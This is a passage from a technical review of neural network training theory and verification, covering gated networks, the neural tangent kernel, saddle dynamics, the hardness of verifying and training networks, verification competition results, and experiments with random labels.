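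This affects what the network does on new tasks. Saxe and colleagues studied a network with several input channels and several output channels, which had to carry the signal from any chosen input to any chosen output. It could learn a separate pathway for each combination or send all of them through a shared middle layer. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, but the shared one learns faster, so it produces most of the network's output by the time the error is gone. It also handles combinations that never occurred in training. In a test with images of handwritten digits and 10,000 combinations, training on about 40% of the combinations was enough for the network to do equally well on the rest. This worked only when the starting weights were small.

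A ReLU network sets its own gates, so the theory can predict its training only if we can work out those gates beforehand. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) note in *Make Haste Slowly* that every ReLU network has an exact gated equivalent, because we can record its gates during training and copy them. This can't predict the training, because we must train the original network before we can make the copy. The copy also explains little if it has as many pathways as the original has neurons, but the equivalence becomes useful when a few pathways are enough to reproduce the network.

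Their first example adds a third input to XOR, equal to the target multiplied by a number Δ. If Δ is above zero, a linear function can compute the target from this input alone. Two gatings look natural. One has a pathway for each target value and uses only the third input, and the other has a pathway for each corner. When the loss is summed over the examples, each pathway has strength 2Δ in the first gating and √(2 + Δ²) in the second.

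| Δ | One pathway per target | One pathway per corner | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 | Per corner |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.50 | Per corner |
| 0.816 | 1.63 | 1.63 | Equal |
| 1.2 | 2.40 | 1.85 | Per target |

In simulations, a ReLU network followed whichever gated network learned faster. When Δ is between 0 and about 0.82, it therefore learns a nonlinear solution even though a linear one exists. The formula predicts the switching point without a training run, but someone must first guess the two candidate gatings.

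In a harder task, the network receives an item and one of three contexts and must list the item's properties, some of which apply only in one context. Jarvis and colleagues found that four pathways reproduced the network's training, one that was always on and three that were each on in two of the three contexts. No neurons were specific to one context, though one might expect the network to develop a group of neurons for each. With four or five contexts, the network again had one pathway that was always on, and each of the others was off in only one context.

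They argue that no other gating could match the ReLU network's loss curve. Part of the argument is a short proof that a neuron's gate can't depend on arbitrary combinations of item and context. The neuron's weighted input is the sum of one weight for the item and one for the context. Suppose the neuron is on for item A in context 2 and for item B in context 1, but off for A in context 1 and for B in context 2. The two "on" sums would then have a positive total, and the two "off" sums would not. This is impossible because both totals contain the same four weights. The last step rules out the one remaining alternative by comparing simulated loss curves, so the uniqueness result depends partly on simulation.

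The gated model matched the networks less exactly when they had a second hidden layer. Over 100 runs, the networks aligned with the data at different times, so the model reproduced the typical run and the amount of variation but not each run's curve. Jarvis and colleagues propose finding the pathways automatically by grouping neurons that switch on for the same examples. Their method uses gates recorded from completed runs, so it helps to explain a network but not to predict its behaviour in advance.

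### Averaging over random data

If the inputs are random, another approach is to average over the gates. In a teacher-student model, a student network learns from targets produced by a teacher network with fixed weights. Simon and colleagues list work on this model, starting with Saad and Solla's 1995 paper, among the solved nonlinear cases.

If the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, the weighted inputs of all the student and teacher neurons are jointly Gaussian. Their distribution then depends only on the dot products between the neurons' weight lists, which physicists call overlaps. For example, two ReLU neurons whose weights are at an angle of φ degrees are both on with probability (180 − φ)/360, whatever the number of inputs.

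The expected error also depends only on the overlaps, so its formula is the same for any number of inputs. If the student and the teacher each consist of one ReLU neuron with a weight vector of length 1, the average of half the squared error is 0.34 when the angle between the two vectors is 90 degrees, 0.20 at 60 degrees, 0.06 at 30 degrees and zero when they point in the same direction.

The overlaps can replace the weights in the training equations too. With two student neurons, two teacher neurons and 1,000 inputs, the student has 2,000 incoming weights, but only seven overlaps change during training, three among the student's own neurons and four between student and teacher. Each training step changes these overlaps by a small random amount, but as the number of inputs grows, the randomness averages out and the overlaps follow ordinary differential equations. A computer can solve these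 equations in far less time than training a large network would take, and the solution gives the error on new inputs at every moment.

The reduction requires a new example at every step. If training reuses examples, the weights become correlated with the inputs already used. Gabrié and colleagues note that the equations then become much more complicated. They describe deeper networks, in which every layer grows in proportion to the input, as a major challenge for this approach. Photographs and sentences are also not independent Gaussian numbers, so the seven overlaps would not be enough to describe a student trained on them.

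### The neural tangent kernel

In a very wide network, training can leave almost all the gates unchanged. Theorists can then solve networks of any depth and with almost any activation function, though only for one way of scaling the weights.

Let p be the list of all the weights and p₀ their starting values. For small changes, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(x; p) ≈ f(x; p₀) + ∇f(x; p₀)·(p − p₀)

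where ∇f(x; p₀) lists the slopes of the output with respect to each weight. The expression on the right is linear in the weights but can be highly nonlinear in the input x, the opposite of a deep linear network.

Under gradient flow, the weights of this linearised network change according to

τ dp/dt = Σᵢ eᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; p₀)

Multiplying both sides by ∇f(x; p₀) shows how the output for any input x changes:

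τ df(x)/dt = Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) eᵢ, with Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; p₀)·∇f(x′; p₀)

The function Θ is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. Because Θ is constant, the equation is linear and has a standard solution. The table of Θ values for all pairs of training examples has perpendicular eigenvectors, each a pattern of errors across the examples. Each pattern shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to its eigenvalue divided by τ. The same equation gives the outputs for new inputs.

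The small ReLU network from the beginning shows that the kernel is useful but inexact. At the starting weights, the output for the input 1 has slope 1 with respect to both w₁ and v₁, and the output for −1 depends only on w₂ and v₂. So Θ(1, 1) = 2 and Θ(−1, 1) = 0. Since Θ(−1, 1) is zero, we can correctly predict that training on positive numbers will not change the output for −1. But the linearised network reaches its solution at w₁ = v₁ = 1.5, while the real one stops when both weights are √2, or about 1.414. With weights of 1.5, the real network would turn 1 into 2.25 instead of 2. During training, the true value of Θ(1, 1) rises from 2 to 4 instead of staying constant.

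This error shrinks as the network gets wider. Suppose the network has m hidden neurons and divides the sum of their outputs by √m, which keeps the starting output at a moderate size when the weights are random. To change the output by 1, each weight has to move by only about 1/√m, because m small contributions add up. The terms that the Taylor expansion leaves out involve products of two such movements, and each product is about 1/m. Adding m of them and dividing by √m gives an error of about 1/√m, which vanishes as m grows, so training becomes lazy.

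*Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (Chaudhari and Moura, 2026) analyses the gates in a simplified network with one hidden layer and fixed random weights. Training adjusts only the biases, the constants added to each neuron's weighted input. The slope of the output with respect to a bias is a fixed number if the neuron is on and zero if it is off. The kernel for two inputs is therefore proportional to the number of neurons that are on for both, and it changes only when a gate flips.

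Between flips, training is exactly an ordinary least-squares problem whose inputs are the neurons' on-or-off states, and each flip starts a new problem. In a network of m neurons, each bias moves by at most order 1/√m in a fixed training time, so only neurons that start this close to their switching point can flip. Chaudhari and Moura prove that, with high probability, the number of flips per input is at most of order √m. Going from 100 neurons to 10,000 can therefore raise the number of flips about tenfold, while the fraction of neurons that flip falls about tenfold.

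If the network is infinitely wide, one can calculate the kernel from the inputs alone. For XOR, with both layers trained starting from standard random weights, Θ is 2 for a corner with itself, 1/π (about 0.32) for neighbouring corners and 0 for opposite ones. The XOR pattern of errors therefore has eigenvalue 2 − 2/π (about 1.36) and shrinks as e^(−1.36t/τ). There is no plateau, and no neuron has to turn towards a corner, because a large random collection of gates already contains every pattern the task requires.

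### What the kernel leaves out

The same property makes the kernel unrealistic. The hidden neurons' responses to a given input barely change during training, but Simon and colleagues point out that any definition of feature learning requires them to change. Without feature learning, a network can need far more data. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that networks that adapt their features can learn some functions from fewer examples than any kernel method.

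One example is the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, for a network with 1,000 inputs that are each 1 or −1. The kernel of a fully connected, infinitely wide network doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, so x₁x₂x₃ is as hard to learn with it as any of the other 166 million products of three inputs, and the number of examples needed is on a similar scale. A network that can change its features could first strengthen its weights from x₁, which is correlated with the target on its own, then those from x₂, which is easier to detect once the network uses x₁, and then those from x₃.

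*SGD Learning on Neural Networks* proposes a measure of this advantage, called the leap. For targets like this one, it is the largest number of new inputs the network has to discover at once. The target above has a leap of 1, while x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3, because no smaller combination of inputs is correlated with it. The paper conjectures that, with d inputs, training time grows roughly as d² for a leap of 1 or 2 and as d³ for a leap of 3. For 1,000 inputs, d² is a million and d³ is a billion. The paper proves a version of the conjecture for some functions of Gaussian inputs and two-layer networks, under technical assumptions about how training proceeds.

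An infinitely wide network can still learn features if it divides its summed output by m instead of √m. Each weight then has to move much further to produce the same change in output, so the neurons' responses change too. Simon and colleagues describe how to follow the distribution of the neurons' weights in this limit instead of individual neurons. This removes the randomness of the starting weights, but the equation for the distribution is nonlinear and seldom has a closed-form solution. Researchers can therefore solve the limit in which features stay fixed, but they usually have to compute this more realistic one numerically.

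### Small starting weights in nonlinear networks

Linear networks with small starting weights learn one mode at a time as they move from saddle to saddle. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extends this picture to fully connected networks, convolutional networks (which apply the same small filter across an image) and networks with attention. In each of them, training can go through increasingly complex solutions, which need more hidden units. These units are neurons in fully connected networks, filters in convolutional networks and heads in networks with attention.

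Such saddles exist because, in the ReLU equations, a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero has both slopes equal to zero, so it stays unused. Adding a hundred unused neurons to a three-neuron network at its best solution gives a network in which the slopes for all 103 neurons are zero, although the loss could fall further if one of the unused neurons started to grow. A neuron whose weights start close to zero grows slowly, so the larger network can remain near the three-neuron solution for a long time before the loss drops again. In a ReLU network with a single input, each additional neuron adds at most one bend to the graph of the network's function.

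This explains the plateaus without solving for the path between them. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), a paper on training from small initial weights, lists the cases in which researchers have proved that training moves from saddle to saddle. These are mainly linear networks and two-layer nonlinear networks with particular training data. The paper describes as an open problem a proof that covers the whole of training, especially in deeper networks.

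The available theory of deep ReLU networks covers the start of training. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot) studies how such a network leaves the saddle point where all weights are zero. It proves that, along the best escape direction, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other in that layer. By layer 16, the largest is at least twice any other, so the deeper layers start out close to rank 1. Earlier theory of this process in deep nonlinear networks relied on cases where the network was equivalent to a linear one. Experiments with deep ReLU networks show several plateaus, but the theorem covers only the first escape.

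### The missing general model

Each of these solutions avoids part of the original difficulty. Gated linear networks need gates supplied from outside the network, teacher-student models need simple random inputs, and the tangent kernel needs features that stay fixed. Simon and colleagues mention other solved cases, including two-layer networks whose neurons square their input, simplified forms of attention, and networks that learn modular arithmetic. The researchers find no framework that connects them.

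They put this gap first in their list of open problems for the theory. Deep linear networks have nonlinear training but compute linear functions, while kernel methods compute nonlinear functions but have linear training. Researchers lack a solvable class of models that is deep, nonlinear in both respects and applicable to more than one task. Such a model would also have to explain features of modern networks that neither simplification includes, such as normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers, and the tendency of sharpness to rise during training.

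## What can be proved from a network's code and weights

Nobody has a general solution for how nonlinear networks train, but a trained network is a fixed formula that anyone with its weights can write down. Even so, it is hard in general to prove what the network does for every possible input, or to prove in advance what training can achieve. Theorists have worked out quite precisely in what ways these problems are hard.

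### Linear pieces

If all the gates of a ReLU network stay fixed, its output is a linear function of its input, plus a constant if the neurons have biases. Each pattern of open and closed gates has its own linear formula, so the graph of the network's output consists of flat pieces joined at their edges. The small network from the beginning has two pieces, and after training it multiplies positive inputs by 2 and negative inputs by −0.5.

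In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron's gate switches along one boundary. With one input the boundary is a point, with two it is a straight line, and with three it is a plane. If there are n neurons and d inputs, these boundaries cut the input space into at most

1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d)

pieces, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, so three neurons with two inputs can never show all eight of their conceivable gate patterns. For 100 neurons the formula gives:

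| Inputs | Largest possible number of pieces |
|---|---|
| 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10¹³ |
| 784 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The last row has the dimensions of the digit-reading network described at the start.

Extra layers can multiply the pieces. Two neurons can compute 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as x reaches 1. Feeding the result into a second copy doubles the number of pieces, because each rise or fall covers the whole range from 0 to 1, and the second copy turns it into both a rise and a fall. Ten such layers use 20 neurons and produce 1,024 pieces, whereas 20 neurons in a single layer produce at most 21.

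Folding this efficient requires carefully chosen weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that with random starting weights, the average number of gate patterns is at most roughly the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs, whatever the depth. For 20 neurons and one input, that means about 20 pieces instead of 1,024. In their experiments, the numbers stayed near this level during training. With hundreds of inputs, however, the bound is far too large to help anyone examine the pieces one by one.

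### Checking every input

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) examines the problem of deciding whether a given network can produce a certain kind of output for a certain range of inputs. One set of linear conditions defines the inputs and another defines the outputs. If the output conditions describe a failure, the network is safe when no input that meets the first set produces an output that meets the second.

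Katz, Barrett and colleagues argued in *Reluplex* (2017) that this problem is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that can be checked quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. No known method solves every case of one quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Here the evidence for a "yes" is an input that makes the network fail, which anyone can check by running the network. A safety engineer hopes for a "no", meaning that no such input exists, but there may be no comparably short evidence for that answer.

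The proof of hardness turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, one has to choose true or false for each of several variables so that every clause in a list has at least one true item among its three. For example:

- X₀ or X₁ or X₂
- not X₀, or X₁, or not X₂
- not X₁, or X₂, or X₃

The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 standing for true. For each clause, T is the sum of its three items, where a variable counts as x and its negation as 1 − x. If every input is 0 or 1, a ReLU neuron that computes max(0, 1 − T) outputs 0 when the clause is satisfied and 1 when all three items are false. But inputs can also be fractions. If every input is ½, each total is 1.5 and every clause neuron outputs 0, although no variable has been set to true or false. So the network also needs two neurons per variable to compute max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½), the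 distance of x from ½, which reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is 0 or 1.

The output is the sum of the distances minus the sum of the clause neurons. With four variables it can't exceed 2.

| Inputs | Sum of distances | Clauses violated | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ½, ½, ½, ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network can output 2 if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for deciding whether any network can produce a given output could therefore be used to solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast, and so every other problem in NP.

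This version of the network is from Sälzer and Lange. They found that the test *Reluplex* used for whether an input was close to 0 or 1 also accepted every number in between, including ½. They corrected this and filled a gap in the other half of the proof, which has to show that the problem is in NP, and the conclusion still holds.

The network in the example has only one hidden layer, with 11 neurons, and one output, so the difficulty arises even in simple architectures. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-hard even if every weight and bias has one of three values, one negative, one zero and one positive. Limiting the number of ReLU neurons does make the problem tractable. Once we know which gates are open, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and standard methods solve them quickly. A network with n ReLU neurons has at most 2ⁿ gate patterns to try, which is manageable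 for 10 neurons but infeasible for 300 unless most of the patterns can be ruled out together.

### The best possible weights

The corresponding question about training is whether, for a given architecture, data set and target error, any weights bring the total error down to the target. The question does not involve gradient descent.

In *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete*, Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) proved that training a neural network whose weights can be any real numbers is exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. The class of problems no harder than this is called ∃R, or the existential theory of the reals. It contains NP, and most experts expect it to be strictly larger.

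Their proof had a weakness, because they could choose which neurons to connect and chose an architecture that is particularly difficult to train. Their neurons also had no nonlinearity. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2023) point out in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃R-Complete* that a fully connected network could have fitted the same data trivially. They proved the same result for a much more ordinary network, which is fully connected and has two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The result holds even when the target error is zero and the data contain only 13 different labels. With one output instead of two, the problem is in NP.

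They also show that some data sets of whole numbers can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights. A computer that stores weights as fractions therefore can't store an exact solution, however many digits it uses. The small ReLU network also ended training with irrational weights, two of √2, but weights of 1 and 2 would have doubled positive numbers just as well.

These hard cases arise only when the hidden layer is small compared with the data. If a network has more hidden neurons than examples, and no two examples give different targets for the same input, then some weights always fit the data exactly, so the answer is "yes" without any search. Bertschinger and colleagues stress that they study only training error, and only in the worst case, and that gradient descent routinely trains networks with millions of neurons.

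### Weights with finitely many digits

This difficulty may come partly from allowing the weights to be any real numbers, whereas actual weights have finitely many digits. *Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) asks the same question about training but requires the weights to be fractions whose length in bits is bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. For deep networks with ReLU or another activation function made of straight segments, the problem is then NP-complete, so it is still hard but now within NP.

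For polynomial activation functions, such as x², the problem is harder than that. It is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle, whereas an NP-complete problem only requires deciding whether a solution exists. Squaring 0.3 repeatedly gives 0.09, then 0.0081, then 0.00006561, so the number of decimal places doubles at every layer and passes a billion after 30 layers. A ReLU neuron never lengthens a number, and multiplying by a weight with one decimal place adds only one more. The difficulty comes from mixing squaring with addition, which can produce long numbers in which a particular digit is very hard to find. Repeated squaring alone also produces long numbers, but they are easy to describe. Under standard assumptions and an additional algebraic conjecture, even finding the sign of a single slope can then be intractable.

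These results depend on exact arithmetic, too. The proof about counting uses an unusual loss function that picks out one digit of a very long number. Doron-Arad and Mossel show that if the computer rounds the output of every activation function to a fixed number of bits, as real computers do, calculating the output and the slopes takes a reasonable time for polynomial activation functions as well.

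Limiting the weights doesn't always make the problem easier. Again assuming unproved conjectures, Doron-Arad (2024) showed in *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely* that training deep networks whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1 is not in NP. But the neurons in that proof multiply and divide their inputs, so they can produce very large numbers from small weights.

*Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) proves another limit that depends on real numbers. For every learning algorithm, there is some network whose exact function the algorithm cannot recover from any set of examples of the network's behaviour. Accepting an approximate answer partly avoids this limit, and rounding all the numbers removes it. But a program that receives a real number as a series of better and better approximations may never find out which way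 to round it if the number lies exactly on the border between two rounded values.

### Undecidability and emulation

A problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case, even with unlimited time. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop. In *Undecidability of Underfitting in Learning Algorithms*, Sehra, Flores and Montañez prove that it is also undecidable whether a given learning algorithm will underfit a given data set for ever. By their definition, a model underfits if it has absorbed less information from the data than the data set contains.

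The proof constructs a learner that starts with a model that outputs 0 for every input, then runs another program, which can be any program. If that program stops, the learner memorises its single training example. Otherwise it never improves. To know whether this learner will ever fit its data, we would have to know whether the other program stops, and no general method can determine this.

The undecidability comes from the program inside the learner, and the proof would work equally well if the learner had nothing to do with neural networks. The question also has no time limit, but we can decide whether the learner fits its data within a million steps by running it for that long. Sehra and colleagues say that prediction remains possible for special classes of algorithms, including those with a fixed capacity. An actual training program also runs on a machine with finite memory. If it draws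 its random numbers from a generator in the same memory, it must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself. So even the question with no time limit can be answered in principle, though not in practice.

*On the universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that if some program can learn a class of functions from examples in a reasonable time, then a network of reasonable size, with suitable starting weights, can be trained to do about as well. The training method is stochastic gradient descent, which uses random examples at each step. In effect, the starting weights build the other program into the network, and the training steps run it.

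This result suggests that no theory of training can be both simple and completely general, since it would have to account for every possible efficient learning program. The result has much less bearing on networks that start from random weights, as is usual, because those weights are very unlikely to contain a program that someone has designed.

### Whether networks are therefore unpredictable

I don't think these theorems, even taken together, prove that neural networks are unpredictable.

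The theorems about checking and training concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, NP-completeness rules out a fast method that works for every network. The proofs use networks built to encode logic puzzles. A network trained to recognise digits may be much easier to analyse, but the theorems don't establish whether it is.

The ∃R results concern the best possible weights, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to find. Finding those weights and predicting where training will end are separate problems, and one can be hard when the other is easy. For example, it is easy to find two numbers whose product is 1, but when gradient descent was run on this problem near its critical step size, a change of 0.002 in a starting weight decided whether it converged. Conversely, it could be easy to predict that training on a hard data set will get stuck at a mediocre solution.

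Any finite training run can also be predicted by simulating it. Doron-Arad and Mossel show that a step of gradient descent on a ReLU network takes a reasonable time, so simulating a run takes at most that time multiplied by the number of steps. A theorem establishing unpredictability in a stronger sense would have to show that ordinary training from ordinary starting weights is computationally irreducible, and none of the theorems above does this.

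These results do limit what a method of prediction can claim. Sehra and colleagues say that, for their own problem, a predictor must be restricted to some algorithms, sometimes be wrong, or sometimes fail to finish. Anyone who builds a tool for checking networks faces the same choice, and most builders of existing tools have accepted that their tools will sometimes run out of time.

### What verifiers have proved

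Katz and colleagues built such a tool along with their hardness proof. They tested it on 45 networks from a prototype system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had five inputs, such as the speed and course of the two aircraft, and 300 ReLU neurons. The neurons' gates have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable on/off patterns, but in practice the tool could leave most of the gates undecided or discard them. It proved, for example, that a network always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

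Most of today's best tools work by calculating bounds. Take a network with two neurons that computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and suppose we want to prove that its output never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2, which is too high to prove the property. We get a tighter bound by using a straight line as the upper limit for each neuron. On this range max(0, x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When we add the two lines, x cancels and the bound is 1, which proves the property.

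If the lines are still too loose, the tool splits the problem into two cases, one with a certain gate open and the other with it closed, and calculates the bounds again for each. This method is called branch and bound. At worst, the number of cases doubles with every gate, as expected from the theorem, but good bounds often settle a case after a few splits.

Developers compare their tools in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, by proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The networks vary enormously in size:

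| Networks | Weights and biases | Inputs that can vary | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Advice is appropriate to the situation |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Label survives tiny changes to the pixels |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Label survives tiny changes to the pixels |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | Output stays on one side of a given number |
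| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | Label survives changes to one or more pixels |

The number of weights in a network is a poor measure of how much a tool has to prove. The lattice networks have up to 67 million weights but only two inputs, and some of the VGG-16 problems involve changing a single pixel. The transformers are closer to the networks in current use, but the team that entered them had to make them narrow, limit them to two or three layers and replace a standard component. These simplified transformers classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

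The 94% figure also depends on which problems people entered. Participants voted on what to include in the main track, and each problem had a time limit, often a minute or two. Some teams had removed the easiest cases beforehand, which makes the score more impressive, but the problems were not a random sample from the networks people use.

For one of the benchmarks, Kaulen trained image classifiers by a method intended to make them easy to verify, then tried to prove for each of 10,000 test images that the classifier gives the right label whenever no pixel changes by more than 2 on a brightness scale of 255. One of these networks classified 83.5% of the unaltered images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved the property for 66%. It reached no answer within 1,000 seconds for another 6.6%. When the permitted change was 8, a network trained for that larger change classified 57% of the unaltered images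 correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved the property for 35%.

Verification tools can themselves be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, NeuralSAT had 94 and Agate had 955, which Agate's developer partly blames on a last-minute bug. To catch such errors, one benchmark uses 100 logic puzzles with known answers, converted into networks in much the same way as in the hardness proof. Rounding can also cause errors, because many tools analyse the network as if it used exact real numbers, while it actually runs in floating-point arithmetic. A counterexample very close to the limit may therefore work in one and not in the other. An AI coding assistant wrote Vibecheck, the tool in second place, over two months under the direction of two researchers. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every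 tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the tool itself.

### Shorter proofs and estimates

Verifiers mostly prove that a property holds for every input in a small region. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) instead proved how often a network is right over all its inputs. They did this for small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list.

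One can always prove the network's exact accuracy by running it on every possible list and counting the correct answers, but this takes a long time. With 64 possible numbers and four places in the list, there are about 16.8 million lists, and each further place multiplies this by 64. A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works. For instance, if the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output, one can prove these two facts separately and then bound the effect of everything else that might interfere.

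Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks and found that shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy than the network really had. The shortfall was smaller when the explanation behind the proof described the network more faithfully. The main obstacle was the accumulation of small errors with no evident pattern, because a proof has to allow for all of them pointing in the same direction. A hundred independent errors of about 0.01 typically add up to about 0.1, but the proof must allow for a total of 1, and this gap grows with the size of the network.

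Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety, have proposed giving up the guarantee. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Christiano, Neyman and Xu, describes estimates that treat quantities as independent until someone gives a reason why they are not. Such an estimate can be wrong, and a new argument can change it, but it does not have to be based on the worst case.

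One can estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs. If the weighted input of a ReLU neuron is the sum of many small, independent contributions, it has a roughly Gaussian distribution. If that distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the neuron's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. From the means and variances of all the neurons in one layer, one can estimate those of the next, and so on up to the output. The errors come from correlations between neurons, which training tends to create, so a better estimate has to account for the important correlations.

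The ordinary alternative is to run the network on random inputs and take the average. This works well for common behaviour but not for rare failures, since a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs will probably not show up in a million trials. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton, also of the Alignment Research Center, compared ways of estimating such probabilities for small language models. Extrapolating from the network's internal values worked better than plain sampling, but running the network on inputs found by deliberately searching for the rare output worked better still.

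### Who writes the specification

All these methods need a precise statement of what the network is supposed to do. One line of code is enough to specify the task of finding the largest number in a list. For the collision-avoidance networks, people who understood the task wrote ten properties. In another of the competition's benchmarks, networks predict how to run an electricity grid, and the properties come from physics, since the power flowing into each point has to equal the power flowing out.

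Nobody has such a statement for recognising everyday objects, so the competition's image problems instead require the network to keep the same label for all pictures that differ only slightly from a given labelled picture. A computer can generate thousands of these properties, but each covers only pictures very similar to one original. A proof for 10,000 pictures of cats and dogs therefore does not establish what the network will do with a new photograph.

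A complete specification can make a network harder to verify. Sirri (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Soundness Verification for Neural Networks*, considers networks trained to solve 3-SAT puzzles and asks whether such a network ever declares an unsolvable puzzle solvable. This defines a mistake exactly, but confirming even one suspected mistake requires proving that the puzzle has no solution, which can be very hard. Sirri proves that checking a network for such mistakes is complete for a complexity class believed to be harder than NP.

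In some benchmarks, part of the specification comes from another network. In one, a network generates pictures of a car at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. A proof shows that the two networks agree, but both could be wrong. Another benchmark tests a classifier that has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The benchmark's designers took sentences of this kind, had a program and a language model produce variations, and used another network to convert each version into a list of 30 numbers. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains all the versions of a sentence. A verifier can prove this, but a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box.

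## Experiments that contradicted the assumptions of proofs

Experiments with random labels showed that classical guarantees about generalisation were too loose to rule anything out for real networks. Measurements of sharpness showed that a standard condition in proofs about gradient descent fails under ordinary training settings.

### Random labels

By 2016, networks often had far more weights than training examples and still did well on new data. Theorists usually attributed this either to the limited range of functions an architecture can compute or to regularisation, meaning measures that discourage a network from fitting noise, such as a penalty on large weights. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested both explanations in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by training networks on data whose labels had no relation to the inputs.

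They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. They then trained several networks with the same settings as for the true labels. Without regularisation, the accuracies were:

| Network | Weights | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
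| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly and did no better than guessing on the test images. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. The networks could also fit images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels.

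Regularisation made little difference. Turning it off lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy on true labels from 89.1% to 85.8%. With a weight penalty, the Inception and fully connected networks could still fit the random labels.

### Why the classical bounds are vacuous

A generalisation bound limits the gap between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data. The classical approach bounds this gap for every function in a class at once, where the class contains all the functions the architecture can compute. In the simplest version, if the class has H functions and there are m training examples, then with high probability no function in it has a gap larger than about

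√(ln H / 2m)

The small Inception network has 1,649,402 weights. At 32 bits each, they take up 52.8 million bits, so H is 2 to the power of 52.8 million and the bound is about 19. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is true but vacuous, meaning it rules nothing out.

Rademacher complexity, a more refined measure than a count of weights, is based on how closely the functions in a class can match random labels on the given inputs. When each image has one of two possible labels, it is 1 if the functions can match every labelling and close to 0 if they can match hardly any. Zhang and colleagues point out that their experiment came close to measuring this, and the result suggests a value close to 1, which again gives a vacuous bound.

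Refining a bound cannot help if it ignores the labels, because it then has the same value for true labels as for random ones. The small Inception network had a gap of 90 percentage points with random labels, so a valid bound of this kind must also be at least 90 points for the true labels, even though the actual gap was 14. The same argument rules out explanations based on uniform stability, a worst-case measure of how much replacing one example changes the trained network.

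### Restricting the class

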